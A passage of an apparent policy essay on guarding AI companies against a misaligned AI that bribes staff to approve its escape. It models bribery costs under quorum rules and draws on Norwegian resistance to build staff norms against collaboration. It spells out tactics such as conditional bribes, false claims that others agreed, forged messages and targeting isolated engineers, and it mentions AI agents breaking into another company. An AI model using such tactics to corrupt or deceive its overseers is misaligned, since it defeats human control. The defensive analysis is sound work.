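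Suppose five approvers vote on an action that needs three yes votes, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 if it went ahead. The AI promises each approver 11 if she votes yes and her vote is decisive, meaning that the action would fail without it. It promises her 1 if she votes yes and her vote is not decisive.

| How many of the other four vote yes | Her result if she votes no | Her result if she votes yes |
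|---|---|---|
| None or one (the action fails either way) | 0 | 1 |
| Two (her vote is decisive) | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| Three or four (the action passes either way) | −10 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

She is better off by 1 if she votes yes, whatever the others do. The others reason the same way, so all five vote yes. Since three votes would have been enough, nobody's vote is decisive, and the AI pays each of them 1, for a total of 5. Each approver has lost 10 and gained 1. This committee is cheaper to corrupt than one official with sole authority, whom the AI would have had to pay more than 10.

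Approvers can't solve this by talking to one another, because each still gains by breaking any promise to vote no. The result holds for a committee of any size, as long as the action can pass without a unanimous vote. If all five must approve, a single no vote blocks the action, so the AI has to pay each of them 11, for a total of 55.

The cheap version requires the AI to see how each person voted. Dal Bó (2004), an earlier version of *Bribing Voters*, also considers secret votes, where the buyer can pay only according to the result. The AI would then have to compensate three approvers for their full loss, which would cost just over 30. The cost is the same if the AI can see individual votes but can't make one person's payment depend on how the others voted.

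The approvers must also believe the promise of 11, even though the AI expects never to pay it. An approver who thinks the AI is only 50% likely to pay would refuse, because an expected 5.5 does not make up for losing 10. The AI could promise 30 instead, which costs it nothing extra as long as nobody's vote turns out to be decisive, but the approver may find the larger promise harder to believe.

Dal Bó's basic model also assumes that people care only about the outcome, not how they voted. Suppose each approver also loses 4 by voting yes, from guilt or because she may have to answer for it. The AI must now compensate all five for that loss, so its bill rises to a little over 20. A company can increase each approver's loss by making her give a signed reason for each decision. But the AI must not be able to read the signatures, since it could use them to check whether someone had earned a bribe.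 A tamper-evident record that only an outside investigator can open would keep approvers accountable while hiding their signatures from the AI.

Approvers would also have to believe that their votes are secret. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* reports a survey experiment in Mexico in which receiving goods from a candidate made voters less confident that their ballots were secret. An approver might similarly take an AI's offer of a bribe as evidence that it can see her vote, especially if it already runs on many of the company's computers.

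These calculations ignore the possibility that somebody reports the offer. An AI that bribes five people to get three votes gives five people the chance to expose it, so the cheapest plan may be the most dangerous for the AI.

### Spare approvers and the price of unanimity

Even an AI that offers everyone the same simple bribe can exploit approvers' belief that their votes don't matter. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) consider a buyer who makes offers openly and wants to be certain of winning, but doesn't know how strongly each member opposes the proposal.

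Suppose each approver would lose between zero and $9 million if the action passed, with every amount equally likely. If there are two approvers and both must consent, the AI has to offer each the maximum, for a total of $18 million. If the company adds a third approver, perhaps to cover for holidays, but still requires only two approvals, the AI can bribe all three for a total of just over $8 million, less than half as much. Each approver accepts less because she knows the action may pass without her consent. Increasing the number of approvers and the number of required approvals in the same proportion raises the total bribe, but by less than that proportion.

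Unanimity prevents this discount but slows legitimate work. Suppose each of five approvers has a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable or mistakenly refusing a harmless request. Such a request would be wrongly blocked about 1 per cent of the time if the rule required three approvals, and 41 per cent of the time if it required all five. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also cite earlier research finding that unanimity makes it harder for a group to combine what its members know.

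A company can get some of the benefit of unanimity from a slightly weaker rule. If it is confident that at least one of the five approvers would never take a bribe, it can require four approvals. Each of the other four votes is then decisive, and the AI has to pay 44 in bribes. Alternatively, Dal Bó suggests that a committee could vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for a particular decision. If any one member can demand unanimity, bribery becomes as expensive as if it were always required, but if all the members have to agree to require it, the AI need only compensate one of them to prevent it. Letting any approver demand unanimity gives everyone a veto, so it suits only rare and very dangerous actions such as moving the weights.

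Emergency shutdowns need the opposite rule, since one corrupt official could block a shutdown that needed everyone's consent. If any one of five approvers can order a pause, the AI has to corrupt all five to prevent one. Restarting the system could require four approvals. False alarms would be harmful when hospitals or power companies depend on the system, so the first step might be a short pause, with the quorum deciding whether to extend it. The NIST advice in the draft standard also warns against requiring two approvals without considering emergencies that need an immediate response.

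People can be slow to stop an AI even when no quorum is required. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

### When AI agents do the work and give the advice

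Approval rules protect a company less when people review few actions. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the companies' own figures that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic has said it is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as its agents take on more research, but it has not said which decisions.

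When a company replaces an operator with an AI agent, a misaligned AI needs to recruit one fewer person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar argument about human leaders who want to seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, but an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check. Having fewer operators also leaves fewer colleagues to notice something odd and makes random pairing less effective against collusion. If two approvers are colluding, a random draw of two picks them both once in 190 times when there are 20 approvers, but once in ten times when there are five.

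Several copies of a model are not independent approvers. If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being misaligned and approving its own escape, five copies have about the same chance of all approving it. Even models from different companies may share some faults, because they may have learned from much of the same data. An AI should therefore be able to block a dangerous action, but its approval should not count towards the quorum.

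A quorum of people can also fail if they all take advice from the same AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, and the trial did not involve approving an AI's escape. As an illustration, suppose an AI adviser could mislead each approver 86 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would get at least three of five approvals 98 per cent of the time, so a committee that required only three would be easier to mislead than one person. Requiring all five would reduce the AI's success rate to 47 per cent.

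A company could ask approvers to write down their decisions before they see the AI's recommendation or anyone else's vote. At least one approver could work only from the original evidence, with a specialist to explain it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how often approvers reject deliberately flawed proposals, much as American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Even a large number of approvers provides little protection if they accept most of the flawed proposals.

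### Approvers outside the company

Colleagues share an employer, an AI assistant and often a large stake in the company's success, so an approver who works elsewhere would be more independent. ICANN, which manages the master key of the internet's domain-name system, already relies on outsiders. It normally uses the master key at filmed ceremonies that require at least three of seven volunteers from the internet community, each of whom holds the key to a separate safe-deposit box. Such safeguards can cause delays, as in February 2020, when a ceremony had to wait because a safe would not open.

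Outsiders have begun to work inside AI companies, but as inspectors. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

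The chief executives of both companies have since promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this access should be continuous and that evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every three months. Serious concerns should go to the board and, if the company fails to resolve them, eventually to a government body. They cite inspectors in nuclear power and banking as precedents. These proposals would let outsiders see and report dangerous decisions but not veto them.

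An outside body could have a real veto if it held a share of the split key that unlocks the weights. Suppose that moving the weights required one of 20 company approvers and one of five outside approvers, and that each insider had a one in 20 chance of accepting the AI's offer. If each outsider had only a one in 1,000 chance of accepting, the AI's chance of finding both helpers would be about 0.3 per cent, compared with 26 per cent when any two insiders are enough. Even if outsiders were as easy to tempt as insiders, the chance would fall to about 15 per cent, because one of the helpers would have to come from the group of five.

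An outside veto would also bind senior managers. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that holds even against a company's own executives and warn that a powerful leader could dismantle many safeguards. If a regulator or court appoints the person who holds the veto, the chief executive cannot dismiss that person for refusing to approve something, as he could an employee.

Companies would reasonably object that outsiders might leak trade secrets, or that a regulator might use its veto to settle an unrelated dispute. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising inspectors and making them wait before they can join a competitor. The same rules could apply to outside approvers. The veto should cover only a short published list of actions, such as copying the weights to a new site or switching off monitoring. Outsiders would also need advice from a source other than the company's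 own AI, because otherwise one system could mislead every approver.

### Larger offers, later payment and a winning AI

A quorum makes a large offer more expensive for the AI, but a large enough offer can still succeed because it tempts everyone more. If half of people would accept it, a list of 20 approvers would almost certainly include enough helpers to meet any practical quorum. A company should therefore combine quorums with limits that no approval can lift, such as a physical cap on how fast data can leave the building, which the level 5 draft also recommends.

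Deferred payment weakens the protection that unanimity gives against bribery. The difference between 5 and 55 matters to an AI with limited money today, but hardly at all to one that promises a share of everything it hopes to own. But that AI has to persuade several people to trust it. If each of three approvers independently has a one in ten chance of believing the promise, and acts only if she believes it, all three will act once in 1,000 times. An approver who has seen a colleague accept is much more likely to accept too, so approvers should not learn how the others voted until the decision is final.

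Quorums help most when the AI recruits people in secret, since it has to approach more than one person and anyone who refuses may report it. This protection disappears if the AI can persuade the first collaborator to choose the second, because she may know which colleague would keep quiet. Selecting approvers at random makes that knowledge less useful.

When the AI seems to be winning, approvers may all change sides together. Of the possible correlated failures, this is the one that requiring more signatures does least to prevent. The AI can encourage it by telling each approver that the others have already agreed. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa apparently tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. An honest approver who believed such a claim might think it pointless to refuse, even though her refusal would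 still stop the action if the rule required unanimity. A company should therefore make sure that each approver knows when her refusal alone can stop an action, and give her a way to reach an outside investigator without going through the AI.

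## Norms agreed in advance and the cost to reputation

An approver who knows that she can stop a dangerous action by refusing has one more reason to refuse if she expects her colleagues to despise anyone who helps a misaligned AI. Social norms work through such expectations. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most others follow it and expect them to follow it too, perhaps under threat of punishment. People can enforce such a rule without a court, as soon as they learn that somebody has broken it.

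Fear for her reputation deters an engineer from breaking a norm only if she knows the norm, expects other people to enforce it, thinks they may find out that she broke it, and cares what they think of her. Suppose she values the respect of everyone in her field, including the work and friendships it brings, at $5 million. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will find out, and expects half of them to shun her if they do, her expected loss is $2 million. If she is sure that nobody will find out, her expected loss is zero, however strongly her colleagues would disapprove.

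She may also have accepted the rule as her own, so that it restrains her even when nobody is watching. A norm can therefore raise both the penalty, S, and the moral cost of helping, m, in the earlier inequality. Secrecy removes the threat to her reputation, but an AI still has to change her mind about the rule to overcome her conscience.

### Why the agreement has to come first

An engineer who has just been offered $5 million by a misaligned AI is a poor judge of whether accepting would be wrong. She has a strong motive to decide that sharing one file doesn't count as helping the AI, and the AI will supply arguments for that view. If she and her colleagues have already agreed that accepting any secret reward from an AI is wrong, she can't take the money without breaking a rule she accepted. She also already knows what her colleagues would think of her taking it, and she could hardly ask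 them while hiding the offer.

Norwegian teachers prepared in this way during the Second World War. Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and gave Vidkun Quisling's small fascist party, Nasjonal Samling, a role in governing it. In December 1941 and January 1942, an underground group of teachers circulated a list of four things to refuse, even if refusing meant prison: joining the party, bringing its propaganda into schools, taking orders from outside the school authorities, and working with its youth movement. Gene Sharp tells their story in *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*, largely through one of their organisers, Haakon Holmboe.

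In February 1942 Quisling declared all teachers members of a new organisation run by the head of his party's paramilitary force. Resistance leaders met secretly in Oslo and concluded that if the teachers accepted this first step, they would have no clear later point at which to refuse. They drafted a short statement of refusal for each teacher to copy, sign and post on the same day. Holmboe received the text in a matchbox. He would have considered 4,000 or 5,000 letters a success, but 8,000 to 10,000 of the country's 12,000 teachers wrote one.

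*Navigating troubled waters* (Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen, 2020) reports that officers across the country arrested about 1,100 teachers on orders from the German Security Police, and that the authorities sent more than 500 of them to forced labour in the far north. Most eventually signed a declaration that they had joined the organisation, but the party more or less gave up trying to make them teach its ideology.

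The Norwegian police did much worse. By January 1941, 30 per cent of policemen had joined Quisling's party. In Kristiansand, 61 of 64 officers followed their chief when he resigned over an order to cooperate with the paramilitaries, but they went back to work after the regime removed him, and no other force copied them. Early agreement explains only part of the difference between the two professions. The SS controlled the police tightly, whereas the Germans cared less about schools, and most teachers shared democratic politics that the police lacked. Still, Hetland and colleagues consider the first autumn and winter crucial, because people could then organise fairly openly and refusing was not yet very dangerous. Staff at AI companies are in a similar position today, because if they refuse an AI's offer, they lose little more than what it offered.

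The police also suffered from vague instructions. In July 1941 the exiled government's justice minister told public servants by radio that they must not let the Germans use them as a tool but had to endure "a certain connection" with the authorities. Two years later, resistance leaders advised police officers to stay in their posts and accepted that this would mean carrying out some illegitimate orders. Many officers took comfort from the lack of condemnation and kept obeying orders.

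People who work with an AI every day can't avoid some connection with it, so a rule against "helping the AI" would be useless to them. Most civil servants in Norway's justice ministry who stayed out of the party drew a more practical line. They refused to handle political cases, leaving them to party members, and continued with their ordinary work.

### Four rules for AI staff

The rules below illustrate what AI staff could agree to. No AI company or researcher is known to have proposed them as a set, though some of the rules have partial counterparts.

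| Rule | Closest counterpart for AI | Older precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Make no private bargain with an AI | Forethought's work on offers that people could make to an AI, which concerns open bargains | Bans on undisclosed gifts to officials |
| Report any approach promptly | OpenAI's training on approaches by human spies | Duties on people with security clearances to report foreign contacts |
| Do not blame anyone who reports | California's SB 53, which protects some employees who report catastrophic risks | Confidential reporting of mistakes by pilots |
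| Refuse to honour gains from collaboration | None known | The Allied declaration of January 1943 on property in occupied countries |

*Illustrative rules.*

The ban on private bargains should cover favours and promises as well as money. An AI that helps an engineer debug her code is doing its job, but if it offers to help her sick son in return for a password or her silence, it is making a bargain. The ban would not apply to an offer that her company has approved and recorded, so researchers could still promise a model something for its honesty.

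An engineer who thinks an AI may have approached her for help should report it within a day, even if she is unsure, because a careful AI would begin with hints. She will do this only if her colleagues treat mistaken reports as normal and don't hold a day's hesitation against her. Formal channels can protect her from dismissal, but they can't stop colleagues from avoiding her.

Under the last rule, people would agree not to hire a collaborator, invest in her company, publish with her or recognise any office she gained through the AI. The Allied governments made a comparable threat in 1943, while Germany still controlled most of Europe. They warned that they might treat property transfers in occupied countries as invalid, even those that looked legal. Anyone who bought a confiscated house after that knew he might lose it if the Allies won.

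### Shunning people while the occupier ruled

A norm against helping an AI would matter most when the AI looked powerful, so the best test is how people treated collaborators while an occupier was still in charge. Atlas Obscura's *During the Nazi Occupation of Norway, Humor Was the Secret Weapon* describes one way Norwegians showed contempt without weapons, an "ice front" on the trams. People would not sit near a German even if the only free seat was beside him. This annoyed the authorities so much that they banned standing.

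Neighbours and colleagues also treated many Norwegian party members coldly. In *Negotiating spaces under German occupation*, the historian Maria Fritsche uses German military court files and other records to show that women who had relationships with German soldiers faced public shaming during the occupation and even more afterwards.

It is hard to tell how many people this deterred. According to *Offspring of Norwegian World War II collaborators as children at risk* (Borge, 2018), about 50,000 Norwegians joined Quisling's party during the occupation. That was roughly one in 60 of a population of three million, and more might have joined if the party had been respectable.

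The norm had much less effect on ordinary paid work. About 175,000 Norwegians worked for the Germans, and Sharp notes that the authorities easily found labourers even for military building projects. After the war the public quickly excused these workers, most of them men, because they had needed to feed their families. Fritsche points out that the public did not show the same understanding to women who had befriended Germans. People seem to have judged acts more by how disloyal they looked than by how much they helped the occupier. A norm about AI could go wrong in the same way if people shamed someone for speaking fondly of a chatbot but not a landlord who asks no questions about a room full of servers.

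The exiled government also made threats from London. In October 1941 it decreed that traitors could lose their civil rights for life, and in January 1942 it made party membership a crime. Convicted members would lose the right to vote, to work in any licensed profession, and to run a company. *Citizen Outcasts* (Seemann 2019) quotes the justice ministry's view that these penalties might hit "just as hard as 3 years' imprisonment" without costing the state anything. The decrees are weak evidence about deterrence because the government mainly wanted to assure the public that collaborators would face justice, so that nobody would lynch them after liberation.

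These penalties would take effect only if Germany lost, so someone who expected a German victory could ignore them. A neighbour who crossed the street to avoid a party member punished the member immediately, regardless of who would win the war. This is the main advantage of ostracism over criminal law, and an AI that hoped to recruit widely would try to prevent ostracism for the same reason.

### The reckoning after 1945

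Norway's punishment of collaborators was the most extensive in Europe. The authorities investigated 92,805 cases, equivalent to 3.2 per cent of the population, according to *The Last Word*, from the introduction to Seemann's later history of the trials. Courts sentenced about 46,000 people for collaboration, about 18,000 of them to prison. They imposed 30 death sentences, and the state carried out 25. Norway imprisoned 633 of every 100,000 people, compared with 596 in Belgium, 419 in the Netherlands, 374 in Denmark and 94 in France.

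Much of this punishment was uneven or unjust. Norway prosecuted even people who had done nothing but join the fascist party, while most other occupied countries had left membership of such a party legal. *Intended Pariahs* (Vaale and Borge, 2024) finds that courts tried about 30,000 of these passive members and usually considered their intent only briefly, which did not meet the requirements of the penal code. The trials largely neglected Norwegians' role in deporting the country's Jews, and business collaborators attracted less attention than party members.

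Officials faced a separate purge. Borge and Vaale (2026) conclude in *Unfaithful servants* that Norway dismissed or disciplined a larger share of its public employees than Denmark did, and probably treated comparable minor cases more harshly.

The stigma also affected people who could not have collaborated. News in English reports an estimate by the politician Bård Vegar Solhjell that party members had around 100,000 children, many of whom were bullied and isolated. Communities often still rejected adults who had served their sentences, although the trials were supposed to let them return.

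The government began to soften its wartime threats in August 1945, before the trials had fully begun, because excluding tens of thousands of people from economic life would have held back recovery. AI companies that threatened collaborators with lifelong exclusion might also relent later, and shrewd collaborators would expect this. A five-year exclusion might deter more than a permanent one if people would be willing to enforce only the shorter one.

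Norwegian history also supports judging people by their acts instead of their opinions or associations. Norwegian journalists, artists and solicitors set up "honour courts" to decide which of their members had collaborated. A panel chosen by staff from several AI companies could likewise hear the evidence before anyone lost a career. This would take time, but without such a panel a misaligned AI could use the norm against its opponents. For example, it might forge and circulate a conversation in which the head of security accepts a bribe, so that his colleagues drive him out.

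### Whether bystanders punish

A norm needs people who will enforce it even when they weren't harmed themselves. In 2004 the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people would do this. In their experiment, one person divided money with another, who had none, and an observer could spend some of her own money to reduce the first person's. Almost two-thirds of observers punished unfair divisions, and they punished the more unfair ones more severely.

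Later work cast doubt on how readily people do this outside such an experiment. In 2013 the psychologist Eric Pedersen and two colleagues removed features of the earlier experiments that might have prompted witnesses to punish. Victims of unfair treatment still punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. Witnesses felt something closer to envy of the person who had gained than to moral anger. Another experiment suggested that people who only imagine such a situation overestimate how angry it would make them.

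Engineers who promise to shun a collaborator may find the promise harder to keep when the collaborator is a friend, or when they partly wish the AI had made them the offer. But they would be potential victims of an AI takeover as well as witnesses to the collaboration, which should make them more willing to punish it. A company could strengthen this willingness by explaining what an escaped model might do to the staff and their families, instead of describing the offence as a breach of policy.

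### Oaths and signatures

A company could ask its staff to swear to these rules, but a well-known finding from research on such promises failed to replicate. In a 2008 study, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less when they reported their own test scores. More than a dozen laboratories repeated the experiment a decade later and found no such effect.

Another influential study, published in 2012 by Lisa Shu and four colleagues, reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same five researchers, with two others, could not reproduce the result. The following year outside analysts showed that the original study had used fabricated data in an experiment on the mileage that drivers reported to an insurer, and the journal retracted the paper.

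The best evidence now comes from *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), which tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Forty-four researchers helped to propose and select the oaths. Ten oaths raised tax compliance significantly compared with no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better, according to the *Management summary* from Prague University of Economics and Business.

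An AI company should therefore test several versions of an oath before adopting one, since a plausible wording may do nothing. Even the best wording would probably change few decisions. The players were strangers on the internet with small sums at stake, and someone who keeps a promise not to cheat over a few pounds might break it for $10 million. But the players also had almost no reputation to lose, so the oath must have worked mainly through conscience. An engineer who swore an oath in front of colleagues would also risk disgrace by breaking it.

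Oaths can also carry formal consequences. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* mentions the Dutch Banker's Oath, which is already in use. Bank staff in the Netherlands who break the rules attached to it can face a disciplinary tribunal, which can bar them from banking for up to three years. A similar arrangement across AI companies would stop a collaborator from moving to a rival.

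### What AI staff have already signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

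The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Their request is about the speed of development, not private dealings with an AI, and is addressed to a government, not to each other.

The statement does show that staff at rival companies can quickly agree on a position and sign their names to it. Timing may have helped, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only a week earlier. Signing was also fairly easy for people whose employers agreed with them. It would be harder for them to promise to report a friend, or to turn down a talented applicant because he once took an AI's money.

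Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares a slowdown to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing ahead, whatever the others do. A rule against private bargains with an AI is easier to keep, because an engineer who refuses an AI's offer loses nothing extra when someone at another company accepts one. Enforcing the rule is more like a slowdown, because a company can gain by hiring a brilliant engineer who had helped an AI while its competitors keep their promise to exclude him. A joint agreement would therefore need to cover hiring, and lawyers would have to check that it was legal.

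### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Some people would not feel ashamed of helping an AI escape, because they believe AI should eventually replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his 1999 book *Robot* that intelligent machines would be our "mind children" and carry humanity's best hopes into the distant future. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, who later shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wrote in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

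Supporters of AI succession see it as continuing the human story. They compare AIs to children, whose parents hope to be surpassed and do not expect to control them forever, and they think it would be wrong to keep greater minds subservient merely because they are not biological. Critics answer that an AI need not value anything that people value, and that nobody has asked most people whether they want to be replaced. The disagreement is partly about ethics, so better evidence about what AI systems are like might not settle it.

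Holding or publishing this view is not collaboration. Someone could welcome a future run by AI and still object to a particular system that had lied to its developers and bribed an engineer. AI companies could ask such a person to accept the narrow rule that nobody should secretly decide the question for everyone else in return for a reward. If the companies treated the belief itself as disloyal, they would repeat Norway's mistake with passive party members and teach people to hide their opinions.

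A norm among AI staff mainly restrains people who want to keep their colleagues' respect. A sincere believer might break it anyway if the people he respects would call him a hero. A gig worker who has never met an AI researcher would not care about researchers' disapproval, even if he had heard of the norm. Many of the people who can access model weights probably want their colleagues' respect, which is one reason to start with them.

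### Fame, secrecy and the fear of being alone

An AI can offer a collaborator enough to outweigh a fixed loss of reputation, just as it can offer her more than the amount of a fine. If the reward is money, it makes little difference whether other people refuse to recognise her gains. Even if nine out of ten people refused to do business with her, she could still buy a house from the tenth, so only legal forfeiture would reliably take the money from her.

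An AI can't give someone prestige directly, because other people have to grant it. It can write a brilliant paper for an engineer, but she won't become famous for it if her field refuses to read it. An executive who wants a place in history gains little if everyone who hears how he earned it is disgusted. A norm can therefore reduce the value of some rewards that banks can't freeze, provided people learn where the rewards came from.

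Norms do less against a reward that the AI promises to deliver after it has won. By then it could force other people to honour the helper's gains, or supply everything the helper wanted without their cooperation. Colleagues can still make such promises less believable by remembering broken ones. In June 1940, leaders of Norway's parliament thought they had reached a deal with the German authorities. According to an article from the University of Oslo, the Germans treated the deal as provisional and did not keep to it, and talks collapsed that September.

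If the AI approaches someone in secret, her reputation is safe until the secret gets out. The norm can still have an effect before then, because her conscience may stop her from helping or other people may refuse the AI and report it. A cautious AI would look for someone with few friends at work, who has less respect to lose and hears less about what colleagues think. Managers who notice that an engineer has become isolated should include her more rather than treat her with suspicion, which would isolate her further.

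When the AI seems to be winning, a norm may hold longer than a legal threat. The Norwegian teachers refused in early 1942, when Germany dominated Europe. Some Norwegians had already discussed how to preserve their way of life if the occupation lasted 30 or 40 years, so not everyone was counting on an early rescue.

A norm of shunning anyone who helps a misaligned AI can collapse if people think others have abandoned it. Suppose that universal shunning would cost an official $10 million, and that the cost is proportional to the share of people who take part. If the AI offers her $6 million and she expects her help to become known, she will refuse as long as she expects more than 60 per cent of people to shun her. The AI can lower that estimate without changing anyone else's mind by faking messages in which her colleagues sound ready to give in.

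One nervous teacher in the Norwegian mountains telephoned Holmboe before posting his letter to check that everyone else was going through with it, although the line was probably tapped. An engineer who made the same call today might hear an AI convincingly imitating her friend's voice. AI staff who adopt such a norm should therefore meet regularly in person to reaffirm it, so that each of them has recently heard from the others directly.
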